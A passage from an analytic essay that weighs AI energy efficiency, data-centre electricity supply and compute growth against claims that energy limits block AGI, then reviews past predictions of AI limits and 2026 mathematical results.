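A median also doesn't show how much energy heavy users consume. If a tenth of prompts went to a reasoning model that used 10 Wh per prompt and the rest used 0.24 Wh each, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be about 1.2 Wh.

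### Accuracy per joule on small machines

A second direct measurement holds the questions constant. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million chat and reasoning questions to models that can run on a personal computer or workstation. They paired each year's best such model with what they considered the best local hardware.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
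|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Hardware | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Questions answered successfully | 23% | 49% | 71% |
| Accuracy per watt, relative to 2023 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes, because watts measure power. Accuracy per joule, which is closer to energy per solved task, rose 18-fold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 to the models and 5.9 to the hardware. They give the period as 16 months in one place, which would mean an almost 9-fold rise per year, but the table covers two years, which would mean about 4-fold per year.

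The models' contribution almost exactly equals the rise in accuracy (71 / 23 = 3.1), so it reflects questions that the 2023 model couldn't answer rather than a saving on those it could. Gundlach and colleagues cite this 3.1-fold gain in support of their own algorithmic estimate, but their estimate is a yearly rate, and 3.1-fold over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year.

The hardware factor spans more time than the table suggests. Nvidia's data sheet for the 2023 card dates from March 2019, and Apple released the M4 Max in late 2024. A 5.9-fold gain over five and a half years is 38 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for leading chips. Both devices ran one question at a time, so the results are weak evidence about a busy data centre.

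### Energy per token across chip generations

Data-centre chips have improved at a similar pace on paper, but measured gains vary a lot. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's H100 with its successor, the B200, requiring the same response speed from both. The B200 used less energy per token in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent and results ranging from 82 percent less energy to 53 percent more. The H100 used less energy mostly when users needed very fast answers, because spreading the work over several H100s was then more efficient.

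A 35 percent saving means 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. The two chips came out roughly two years apart, so the gain is about 24 percent a year, well below 40 percent. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives a much larger gain, 2.8-fold, for a model with 70 billion parameters, but its B200 figure is a projection. It also projects a 2.1-fold gain from the H100 to the H200, a version with more and faster memory. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measured a gain of only 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold on smaller models. Both results may be right, since the models differ in size, but the comparison is a reason to distrust projections from specifications.

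Larger gains come from changing several things at once. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) cites a fall from 3 or 4 joules per token on Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip to 0.39 joules on the H100. The newer setup also stored numbers in 8 bits, so the chip alone doesn't explain the difference.

Lower precision doesn't always save energy. In Chung and colleagues' tests, 8-bit models used a median of 11 percent less energy than 16-bit ones on a busy server, but 30 percent more when the server handled only 8 to 16 requests at once. Converting between number formats takes extra work, and the energy savings outweigh it only when the chip is busy.

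The latest data suggest that software and memory are improving faster than raw computing speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Why the newest abilities still get dearer

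The cost of old abilities can fall while the cost of new ones rises. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best available result costs ten times as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on each of their three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a record score with o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

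Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that about half of the progress on the science test came from spending more. The scores of models below a fixed cost had almost stopped rising on that test. On the other two benchmarks, the best scores rose only 12 to 14 percent faster than they would have at constant cost. On the mathematics test, a 10-cent run matched what a one-dollar run had achieved about three months earlier. They suggest that reinforcement learning explains the difference between the benchmarks, because it can raise scores in mathematics and programming without making each answer more expensive.

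For agents, the main evidence is Ord's December 2025 analysis, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a METR chart of how each agent's time horizon grows with spending on tokens. He calculated an agent's hourly rate by dividing its cost for a task by the hours the task would take a person, so that he could compare it with the rate for a human software engineer, about $120 an hour.

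Every agent on the chart has a point where its hourly rate is lowest. Beyond that point, each extra dollar buys less additional task length, until the curve is nearly flat. At their cheapest, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near the limits of their abilities, they cost much more:

- Grok 4 rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.
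- o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

These rates are for tasks on which the agent fails half the time. At $120 an hour, GPT-5 would cost $240 for each attempt at a two-hour task. If someone could recognise the failures at no cost, each success would cost $480, compared with the $240 the engineer would charge.

Ord also found that agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. He concludes that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't continue, and that affordable uses will fall further behind what is technically possible.

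He calls this moderate evidence and lists its weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and METR had apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, so the models' true costs could be several times lower. He compared agents by time horizon and didn't plot their costs against release dates, so the chart can't show whether costs rise from year to year or merely differ between companies.

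His conclusion that the gap will keep widening holds only if launch costs rise faster than they fall afterwards. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, o3's cost of $350 an hour would drop to between $35 and $70 within a year for the same tasks. An ability that first costs 100 times what users can afford would become affordable after two to three years. If every new ability launched at that multiple, users would stay two to three years behind, and the delay would lengthen only if the multiple rose with each new ability.

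That is a problem for forecasts that assume AGI's economic effects begin with its first demonstration. It is less of an obstacle to the demonstration itself, because a company or government might pay a thousand times the normal price to run such a system once.

### Do cheap models really match the expensive ones?

All these rates depend on the assumption that two models with the same score have the same ability. A newer model's training data may have included the test questions, which researchers call contamination, or the developer may have trained the model on very similar problems. It would then match an older model's score without being as useful. Selecting the cheapest model at each date makes this problem worse, because it favours models that do unusually well on the test for their size.

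In Epoch AI's 2025 data, six benchmarks give 21 price lines, and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, is the final point on nine of them. If Phi 4's scores overstate its general ability, all nine rates of price decline are too high.

Contamination can't explain the whole trend, though. One of the six benchmarks, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, so it has no fixed questions to leak. The fitted price of reaching a given score on it still fell by roughly 10-fold to 240-fold a year. The votes have a different bias, because users may prefer a confident or well-formatted answer to a correct one.

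Epoch AI's warnings about very small models and models trained to imitate larger ones also apply here. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage at the low end, where ordinary models were cheaper. They suspect that each part of a mixture-of-experts model has to exceed a critical size. A benchmark of short questions wouldn't reveal that limit, because a model too small to manage a week-long project might still answer them.

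The caveats matter most for the kind of work AGI would have to do. Most of the price studies use exam questions and short programming tasks. Nobody has yet shown that the energy needed for a day-long project at a fixed reliability falls 4-fold a year.

### The physical limit

Chips can't become more efficient forever. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is

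1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses this principle to derive lower bounds on the power that an intelligent system needs, whatever its hardware.

According to Epoch AI, an H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so each operation takes at least 7.1 × 10^-13 joules. That is 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers erases more than one bit, and an ordinary circuit also discards many intermediate results. The next table uses three assumptions about the number of bits erased.

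| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy per operation | Possible improvement over the H100 | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules | 250 million-fold | 57 |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10^-20 joules | 16 million-fold | 49 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10^-18 joules | 250,000-fold | 37 |

Landauer's limit is no obstacle to progress before 2050. A computer could in theory avoid it by never erasing information, but no commercial AI chip works that way.

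Engineering limits will probably stop ordinary chips from improving long before they reach Landauer's minimum energy. Thermal noise would cause constant errors in a transistor that switched with energy close to that minimum, and chips also use energy to move data through wires, which Landauer's formula leaves out. Efficiency growth of 40 percent a year can last about 14 years if ordinary chips can improve only 100-fold, and about 7 years if they can improve only 10-fold.

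Using existing chips more efficiently could reduce energy use somewhat further. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B in conversation on a B200. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is 64 billion operations for this model, so each operation took about 2.4 × 10^-12 joules. That is more than three times the H100's minimum energy per operation, even though the B200 is the newer chip. During long reasoning, it was about seven times that minimum. Software that kept the chips fully occupied could remove part of this excess, but the reduction could happen only once.

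Many software savings also happen only once. A developer can switch a model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, but can't go much lower. Operators can also save energy by sending easy questions to small models. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a program that chose the right model 80 percent of the time cut energy use by 64 percent, but introducing such a program doesn't produce a further saving the next year. For the 3-fold yearly gain to continue, researchers have to keep finding new methods, and no physical law determines how many remain.

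The following table shows how long efficiency gains would take to close several of the gaps that critics describe, if the rates stayed constant.

| Reduction in energy needed | Chips alone (1.4-fold a year) | Chips and methods (4.2-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 21 years | 5 years |
| 1 million-fold (Ord's estimate for one GPT-sized gain from reinforcement learning) | 41 years | 10 years |
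| 10^20-fold (Coveney and Succi) | 137 years | 32 years |

The last row goes far beyond what the evidence supports. Even sustaining the combined rate for 32 years would require methods that use about a quadrillionth of today's operations, and reaching the chips-only figure would take ordinary chips well past Landauer's limit.

Closing the million-fold gap in ten years would require chips about 25 times as efficient as today's and methods that need about 38,000 times fewer operations for the same result. The chip improvement is physically possible, and past progress makes it plausible. The direct evidence for gains of 3-fold a year covers less than two years of benchmark prices, so assuming that rate will hold for ten years is a guess.

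## Comparing the energy needed with the electricity available

Efficiency gains of 4.2-fold a year would close a million-fold gap in about ten years on their own. AI's electricity supply is also growing, which shortens that time. The error-and-energy objection holds only if the two trends together are too slow.

### How much electricity data centres use

Most world figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. These totals cover all data-centre uses, including bank records and streamed films. *How much electricity does AI consume?* (Ritchie, 2026) separates out the data centres that mainly run AI.

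| | 2025 | 2030, IEA base case |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh, about 1.5% of world electricity | 950 TWh, about 3% |
| AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh, about 0.5% | about 465 TWh, about 1.5% |

Hattiangadi and colleagues put AI's own share of electricity use in 2030 at 3 percent. In the IEA's figures, 3 percent is the share for all data centres, and AI accounts for about half of that.

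The IEA also has one scenario with faster growth and two with slower growth. Ritchie reports that all three fall within about 100 TWh of the base case in 2030. That gives a range of roughly 850 to 1,050 TWh, or 2.5 to 3.1 percent of the 33,600 TWh that the world will use by then, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The range is narrow because data centres take years to build, so companies have already decided much of what will be running in 2030. The scenarios diverge after that. In its newest outlook, from November 2026, the agency projects 1,000 TWh for 2030, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports.

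Figures in gigawatts usually describe capacity, the most power a site can draw, and the average draw is much lower. Using 155 TWh over a year means drawing 18 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The capacity figure is higher partly because capacity grew during the year and partly because sites don't always run at full power.

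AI data centre capacity could quadruple by 2030, from 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA expects another 120 gigawatts of data centres by then, three quarters of it, or 90 gigawatts, for AI. Epoch AI also considers more than 100 gigawatts plausible.

### Power for the largest training runs

A training run needs its power at one time and, usually, in one place. The largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts, according to S&P Global. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect the figure to grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. They start from the growth in training compute, 4-fold to 5-fold a year, and divide it by the yearly gains in chip efficiency and in the length of runs. With middling values this gives

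4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8

The lower end of the forecast continues the past trend in power. Both ends describe how much power developers will want, and Epoch AI warns that suppliers may be unable to provide that much, especially at the upper end.

The biggest sites already have far more power than the training runs of 2025 used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first in November 2026 with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824. Microsoft is building the largest planned site, in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures cover the computers alone, and cooling and power conversion typically add 20 to 40 percent. They are estimates from satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and about one in five is wrong by a factor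 of more than 1.4.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These records have therefore grown 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, which implies a 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing per watt. This matches the 40 percent yearly gain measured on the chips themselves.

Current construction points to slower growth, from 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 to 2,263 in the second quarter of 2028, or about 1.7-fold a year. Companies may still start larger sites in time, since the fastest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years.

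A single site may not be able to power the training runs of 2030. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, while training could require 10 (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Developers could spread a run over several sites and link them with fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has worked through an example of a 10-gigawatt run on a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

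The yearly energy total is a much smaller obstacle. A run of 100 days at 4 to 16 gigawatts would use 10 to 38 TWh, which is 0.03 to 0.11 percent of the world's electricity in 2030.

### What holds up new supply

Data centres cluster in a few regions, so a regional grid can run short of electricity even when data centres use a small share of the national supply. Data centres used just over 5 percent of US electricity in 2025, up from 1.9 percent in 2018, according to Nautilus' *How to Tame AI's Voracious Appetite for Energy*. Ritchie puts the share at more than a quarter in Virginia and more than a fifth in Ireland. Companies have proposed more data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland than the grids there could supply at peak, though they won't build all of them.

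In many places a large customer waits five to ten years for a new grid connection, and manufacturers take two to three years to deliver a transformer. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2030.

Some companies avoid the queue by burning gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site without a grid connection has to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand itself, so it needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. Gas turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and delivery can take about five years.

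Besides electricity, AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that is also in short supply. The IEA expects this shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Until then, memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Even with enough electricity, AI capacity could therefore grow from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to at most about 80 at the end of 2027.

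Ostrovsky thinks US electricity supply will probably keep up with demand. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually outbid other customers for power or build its own supply. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days by using gas turbines. Ostrovsky also cites an estimate that the US grid would have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, all at peak times. Operators would have to interrupt their work to do this, and he concedes that they would already be doing it if it were easy.

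These obstacles explain why forecasts for 2030 fall well short of what companies have announced. The obstacles delay projects, so their effect on AGI depends on how much a delay in power sets back AI progress while chips and methods keep improving.

### Combining supply with efficiency

Suppose that a goal needs G times the effective compute that AI developers have today. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the savings from better methods. If each unit of energy buys r times as much effective compute every year, and the power available grows s-fold, then after t years developers have (r × s)^t times as much as they do now. The wait is therefore

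t = ln(G) / ln(r × s)

With r = 3 and s = 1.5, the product is 4.5. Developers would then wait 4.6 years for G = 10^3, 9.2 years for G = 10^6 and 31 years for G = 10^20.

Each of these values of G corresponds to a published claim:

- 10^20 is Coveney and Succi's factor for cutting an LLM's loss to a tenth.
- 10^6 is Ord's factor for one GPT-sized gain from reinforcement learning.
- 10^3 is the factor for the same gain if newer training algorithms have twice the slope that Ord assumed, as Denain's reply suggests. It is also the lower guess of the commenter Jacob.

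The table uses three values of r from the evidence on efficiency: 1.4 for better chips alone, 4.2 for better chips and methods together, and 9 for the top of the uncertainty range around 4.2. For s, it uses 1.25, the yearly growth that would triple the consumption of AI-focused data centres in five years, and 2.3, the growth of the largest single site. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 1.5-fold in 2025, between these two values.

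| Efficiency, r | Power, s | Wait for 10^3 | Wait for 10^6 | Wait for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.25 | 12 years | 25 years | 82 years |
| 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 years | 12 years | 39 years |
| 4.2 | 1.25 | 4.2 years | 8.3 years | 28 years |
| 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |
| 9 | 1.25 | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 19 years |
| 9 | 2.3 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 15 years |

If AGI needed a million times today's effective compute, developers could not reach that level by 2030 at any of these rates. At the middle rate of efficiency improvement, they would reach it between 2032 and 2035. Energy limits would rule out AGI before 2050 only if G were much larger or methods stopped improving early.

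Delays in the power supply add little to the wait while efficiency keeps improving. With r = 4.2 and s = 1.25, losing a fifth of the power adds ln(1.25)/ln(5.25) years, or about seven weeks. Losing half adds five months. If efficiency gains came only from chips, losing half would add 15 months.

Grok 4 provides a check on the first column. Its training used roughly 150 gigawatt-hours. A run with a thousand times as many operations on the same chips would use 150 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Finishing it in 100 days would take 62 gigawatts. If the energy efficiency of chips improved by 40 percent a year for five years, that would fall to about 12 gigawatts, within Epoch AI's forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for 2030. Even without better methods, a thousandfold increase in operations is close to what the industry is already planning.

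### Where the calculation stops being reliable

Power use can't keep growing for as long as some entries in the table require. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, an average of about 3,300 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt site whose power use grew 2.3-fold a year would need that much in less than ten years, so the longer waits in the rows with s = 2.3 are impossible. At the slower rate, AI-focused data centres would use all the world's electricity after about 28 years if total supply kept growing at 3.6 percent a year.

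In 2025, the world used only about 185 times as much electricity as AI-focused data centres did. Even if AI used all of it, G = 10^20 would require efficiency to improve by a further factor of about 5 × 10^17, and chips and methods would reach physical and practical limits long before that. The waits in the last column are only the formula's results. Coveney and Succi are right that a factor of 10^20 is out of reach, so their argument depends on whether AGI needs a factor anywhere near that large.

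A million-fold increase would require a less absurd amount of power. If AI-focused data centres used a tenth of the world's electricity in 2030, they would have about 22 times as much as in 2025, and efficiency would still have to improve about 46,000-fold.

The middle value of r also mixes inference efficiency with training efficiency. It comes mostly from the falling cost of answering benchmark questions, while the factors from Ord and from Coveney and Succi concern training. The 3-fold yearly gain found by Ho and colleagues is for training, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. If training methods for reasoning models improve more slowly, reaching 10^6 will take longer than the table shows.

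Using price declines for r makes the result far too optimistic. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 40-fold a year, and using that rate with s = 1.25 would cut the wait for a million-fold increase from 8.3 years to 3.5. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but the figures companies publish, such as Google's, aren't rates for a fixed level of capability either.

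Money may limit scaling before electricity does. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that an AI data centre costs about $29 billion per gigawatt. On 2025 chips and methods, a thousandfold increase over Grok 4 takes 17 gigawatts for a year, or roughly $490 billion of data centres. This is conceivable, since five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in total in 2025. A million-fold increase would cost about $490 trillion, around four times the world's yearly economic output. Efficiency gains also reduce these costs. But the IEA warns that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund themselves, so further scaling also depends on whether investors still expect to profit.

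The largest uncertainty is G, because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs. If the missing part is a better training method, AGI might need little more than the leading models already use. It might instead need an idea that no amount of compute can replace, in which case G is undefined. The formula can therefore show how strong the energy objection would be for a given G, but it can't predict when AGI will arrive.

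The wait depends on the logarithm of G, so even a very large error in G changes the wait by a limited amount. With r = 4.2 and s = 1.25, each additional factor of a thousand in G adds 4.2 years, for as long as the trends last. Halving r from 4.2 to 2.1 makes every wait about 70 percent longer. For moderate values of G, measuring how fast methods improve is therefore more useful to both critics and optimists than arguing about the exact size of the gap.

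### Why total consumption rises while efficiency improves

AI uses more electricity even as it becomes much more efficient every year. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper steam power made engines worth using for more purposes, and these new uses burned more coal than was saved on the old ones.

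AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in the year before. If the energy needed for a fixed task fell 4.2-fold over the same year, these centres did 1.5 × 4.2, or about 6.3, times as much work. The IEA reports that major providers' active users increased threefold in about a year. On these figures, the work done per user roughly doubled, though some of that work was training and research.

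Ordinary chat is only a small part of the new work. Ritchie calculates that answering 10 billion chatbot questions a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 percent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. AI companies don't publish how they divide the other 98 percent among training, experiments, video and agents.

Agents could use much more electricity. In Ritchie's example, a heavy user gives an agent 24 tasks a day at about 100 watt-hours each, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours in total. If a billion people did the same every day, they would use 876 TWh a year, almost as much as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. If efficiency improved 4.2-fold a year, the same work would take 50 TWh after two years, but by then people would probably be giving their agents longer tasks.

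This rebound is a reason to expect AI's electricity demand to keep rising, but it doesn't make any particular ability harder to reach. A developer that halves the energy per answer can serve twice as many customers with the same power supply, or keep the same customers and use the saved energy for a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's power. Serving customers takes chips that could be used for training, so strong demand could delay a large run, but the revenue also funds new data centres.

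Showing that AI uses a lot of electricity therefore takes different evidence from showing that electricity limits what AI can do. Climate damage depends on the emissions of the whole industry, whereas a limit on capability depends on whether one developer can get enough power for one system. A run that needed 150,000 TWh would be out of reach however little electricity chatbots used.

Electricity consumption can become a barrier indirectly, if people who object to it stop companies from building data centres. The IEA reports that communities are already opposing data centres because of electricity prices and pollution. If opposition kept AI's power supply at its present level everywhere, s would fall to 1. With r = 4.2, the wait for a million-fold increase would lengthen from 8.3 years to 9.6, provided that companies could still replace old chips with new ones and researchers kept finding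 better methods without more power for their experiments.

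## Comparing past predictions of a limit with results

Several predictions that AI would reach a limit are now old enough to check. A fair check requires the forecaster's own words, the date, the measure of performance and the type of system the forecaster had in mind. For example, results from an agent with a search engine can't refute a claim about LLMs working alone, and a high exam score can't refute a claim about truthfulness.

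It is also hard to judge a probability forecast from one result. In 2026 superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a prize of $1 million. A mathematician working with an AI model solved one in November. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so this result is only weak evidence against the forecasters.

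Optimistic predictions should also be compared with results. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), said it was obvious that the technique would outperform radiologists within five years. Marcus pointed out in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that hospitals had not yet replaced a single radiologist. Replacing radiologists is a harder test than reading scans accurately, but it is a fair one because Hinton also said that people should stop training them.

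Marcus also makes his own prediction in the essay. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made an earlier one in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). Coveney and Succi made another in 2025, as did Shukla.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Measure | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, July 2020 | Much lower error rates are impossible "along current trends" | Error on five kinds of task, including image recognition | Deep learning as practised in 2020 |
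| Marcus in Nautilus, March 2022 | Scaling may be near "a point of diminishing returns" | Toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning, common sense | Larger models of the GPT-3 type |
| Coveney and Succi, July 2025 | Reliability fit for science is "intractable" | Loss, treated as an error | LLMs, but not reasoning models or agents |
| Shukla, December 2025 | Leading models have about 90% of the achievable performance | "General benchmarks", chiefly MMLU-Pro | Leading LLMs |

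### The price of fewer errors in image recognition

Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 research papers and compared the error rates of models with the computation they used. Their longest series was for ImageNet, a set of photographs that models sort into categories. The compute required grew as roughly the 9th power of performance when they counted operations per pass through the network, and as about the 14th power when they counted the hardware and time used for training. Those powers correspond to scaling exponents of 0.11 and 0.07, close to those OpenAI researchers measured for language models in the same year.

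They then extrapolated from the best model of 2020. A power law and an exponential curve fitted the existing results about equally well, so they used both.

| ImageNet error | Operations, power law | Cost, power law | Carbon dioxide, power law | Operations, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (best in 2020) | 10^23 | $1 million | 450 tonnes | 10^23 |
| 5% | 10^28 | $100 billion | 4.5 million tonnes | 10^36 |
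| 1% | 10^37 | $10^20 | 4.5 × 10^16 tonnes | 10^129 |

At 1 percent error, the two curves differ by a factor of 10^92, although the data hardly favour one over the other. Showing only one curve would give readers a false impression of precision.

Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to spend these sums. They predicted that researchers would either find methods that need less computing or see progress stagnate. Their data implied that three years of improvement in methods had the same effect as ten times more computing, though they warned that this might not apply to the best models. If it did apply to them, and chips also improved by 40 percent a year, it would take about ten years to match the 100,000-fold increase in computing needed to cut error from 11.5 to 5 percent.

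Image recognition improved, but the lowest error it reached was 9 percent, by Google's CoCa model in 2022 (Yu, Wang and colleagues, in *CoCa*), not 5 percent. However, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. A model that recognised every picture correctly would therefore probably miss the 5 percent target, however much computing it used. Extrapolating the total error ignores this irreducible part, as it does with a language model's loss.

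Thompson and colleagues warned that the methods of 2020 would become unaffordable, and that warning holds up well. They expected the methods to change, so they were not predicting that deep learning as a whole would stop.

### Marcus's wall

Marcus hedged his claim in 2022, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". His examples came from GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. He also cited a Google paper's conclusion that making such models bigger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy.

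Later LLMs reason far better than the essay led readers to expect, as their work in mathematics in 2026 shows. Marcus was partly right about truthfulness, since chatbots still got 14 percent of questions about voting logistics wrong in October 2026. But developers didn't get from GPT-3 to the models of 2026 by scale alone, so neither result isolates the effect of making a GPT-3-like model bigger.

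Marcus later said in an interview with Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim is harder to test, because it has no date and can be proved wrong only if someone builds AGI by scaling alone. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) made a similar claim in the past tense, that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. This was true in February 2025, but it would also have been true of a method that was going to succeed in 2027.

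Marcus (2024) made a bolder prediction in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, writing that generative AI would "soon flame out", though it wouldn't disappear completely. More than two years later, major providers have about three times as many active users as a year ago, and Anthropic has floated on the stock market. A crash may still come, but it would be too late to fit his prediction.

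Marcus doesn't claim that machines will never match people. In September 2026 he wrote that it isn't true yet that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually" (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

### GPT-4.5 as a sign of what was coming

Coveney and Succi use GPT-4.5 as their main example of diminishing returns. They repeat speculation that it has 5 to 10 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active per token. They also mention Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's 2-trillion-parameter model, which appeared to do poorly for its size. They base this on user sentiment and the model's delayed release.

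This was a reasonable description of GPT-4.5, but one disappointing release is a poor guide to the next two years. In *GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) called that model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and within months OpenAI's pre-training loss began its steepest fall since GPT-4. Research contributed to the fall as well as scaling, but the fall does show that progress in pre-training did not end with the slow period around GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

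Coveney and Succi also wrote that LLMs "lack novelty". They had noticed that several models, when asked for a random number between 1 and 50, all answered 27. This is a weakness in generating random numbers, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can find a new argument.

### The theorems of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

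Some AI proofs are less original. OpenAI also proved a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis in October, and researchers who examined that proof closely found many familiar ideas, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

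Hardly anyone had expected this so early. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because that takes hundreds of steps and models fill gaps with plausible-sounding filler. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had then found a smaller result about the same function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Buzzard and the magazine were describing the situation that summer, so the November result doesn't prove either of them wrong. But their remarks would have badly misled anyone who read them as a forecast for the next few years.

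These proofs don't refute Coveney and Succi's claim, which excluded reasoning models and agents. A defender could add that the Riemann result depended on a human mathematician and a proof checker. But the proofs make the claim much less useful for forecasting, because they show that an LLM can be part of a system that meets the strictest standard of correctness in science.

### Why a proof checker suits these systems

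The compounding formula shows how much the checker contributes. Suppose a model wrote 17 million lines with no checking, and one fatal error would ruin the proof. To have an even chance of success, it could make such an error in only

0.69 / 17,000,000 = 4 × 10^-8

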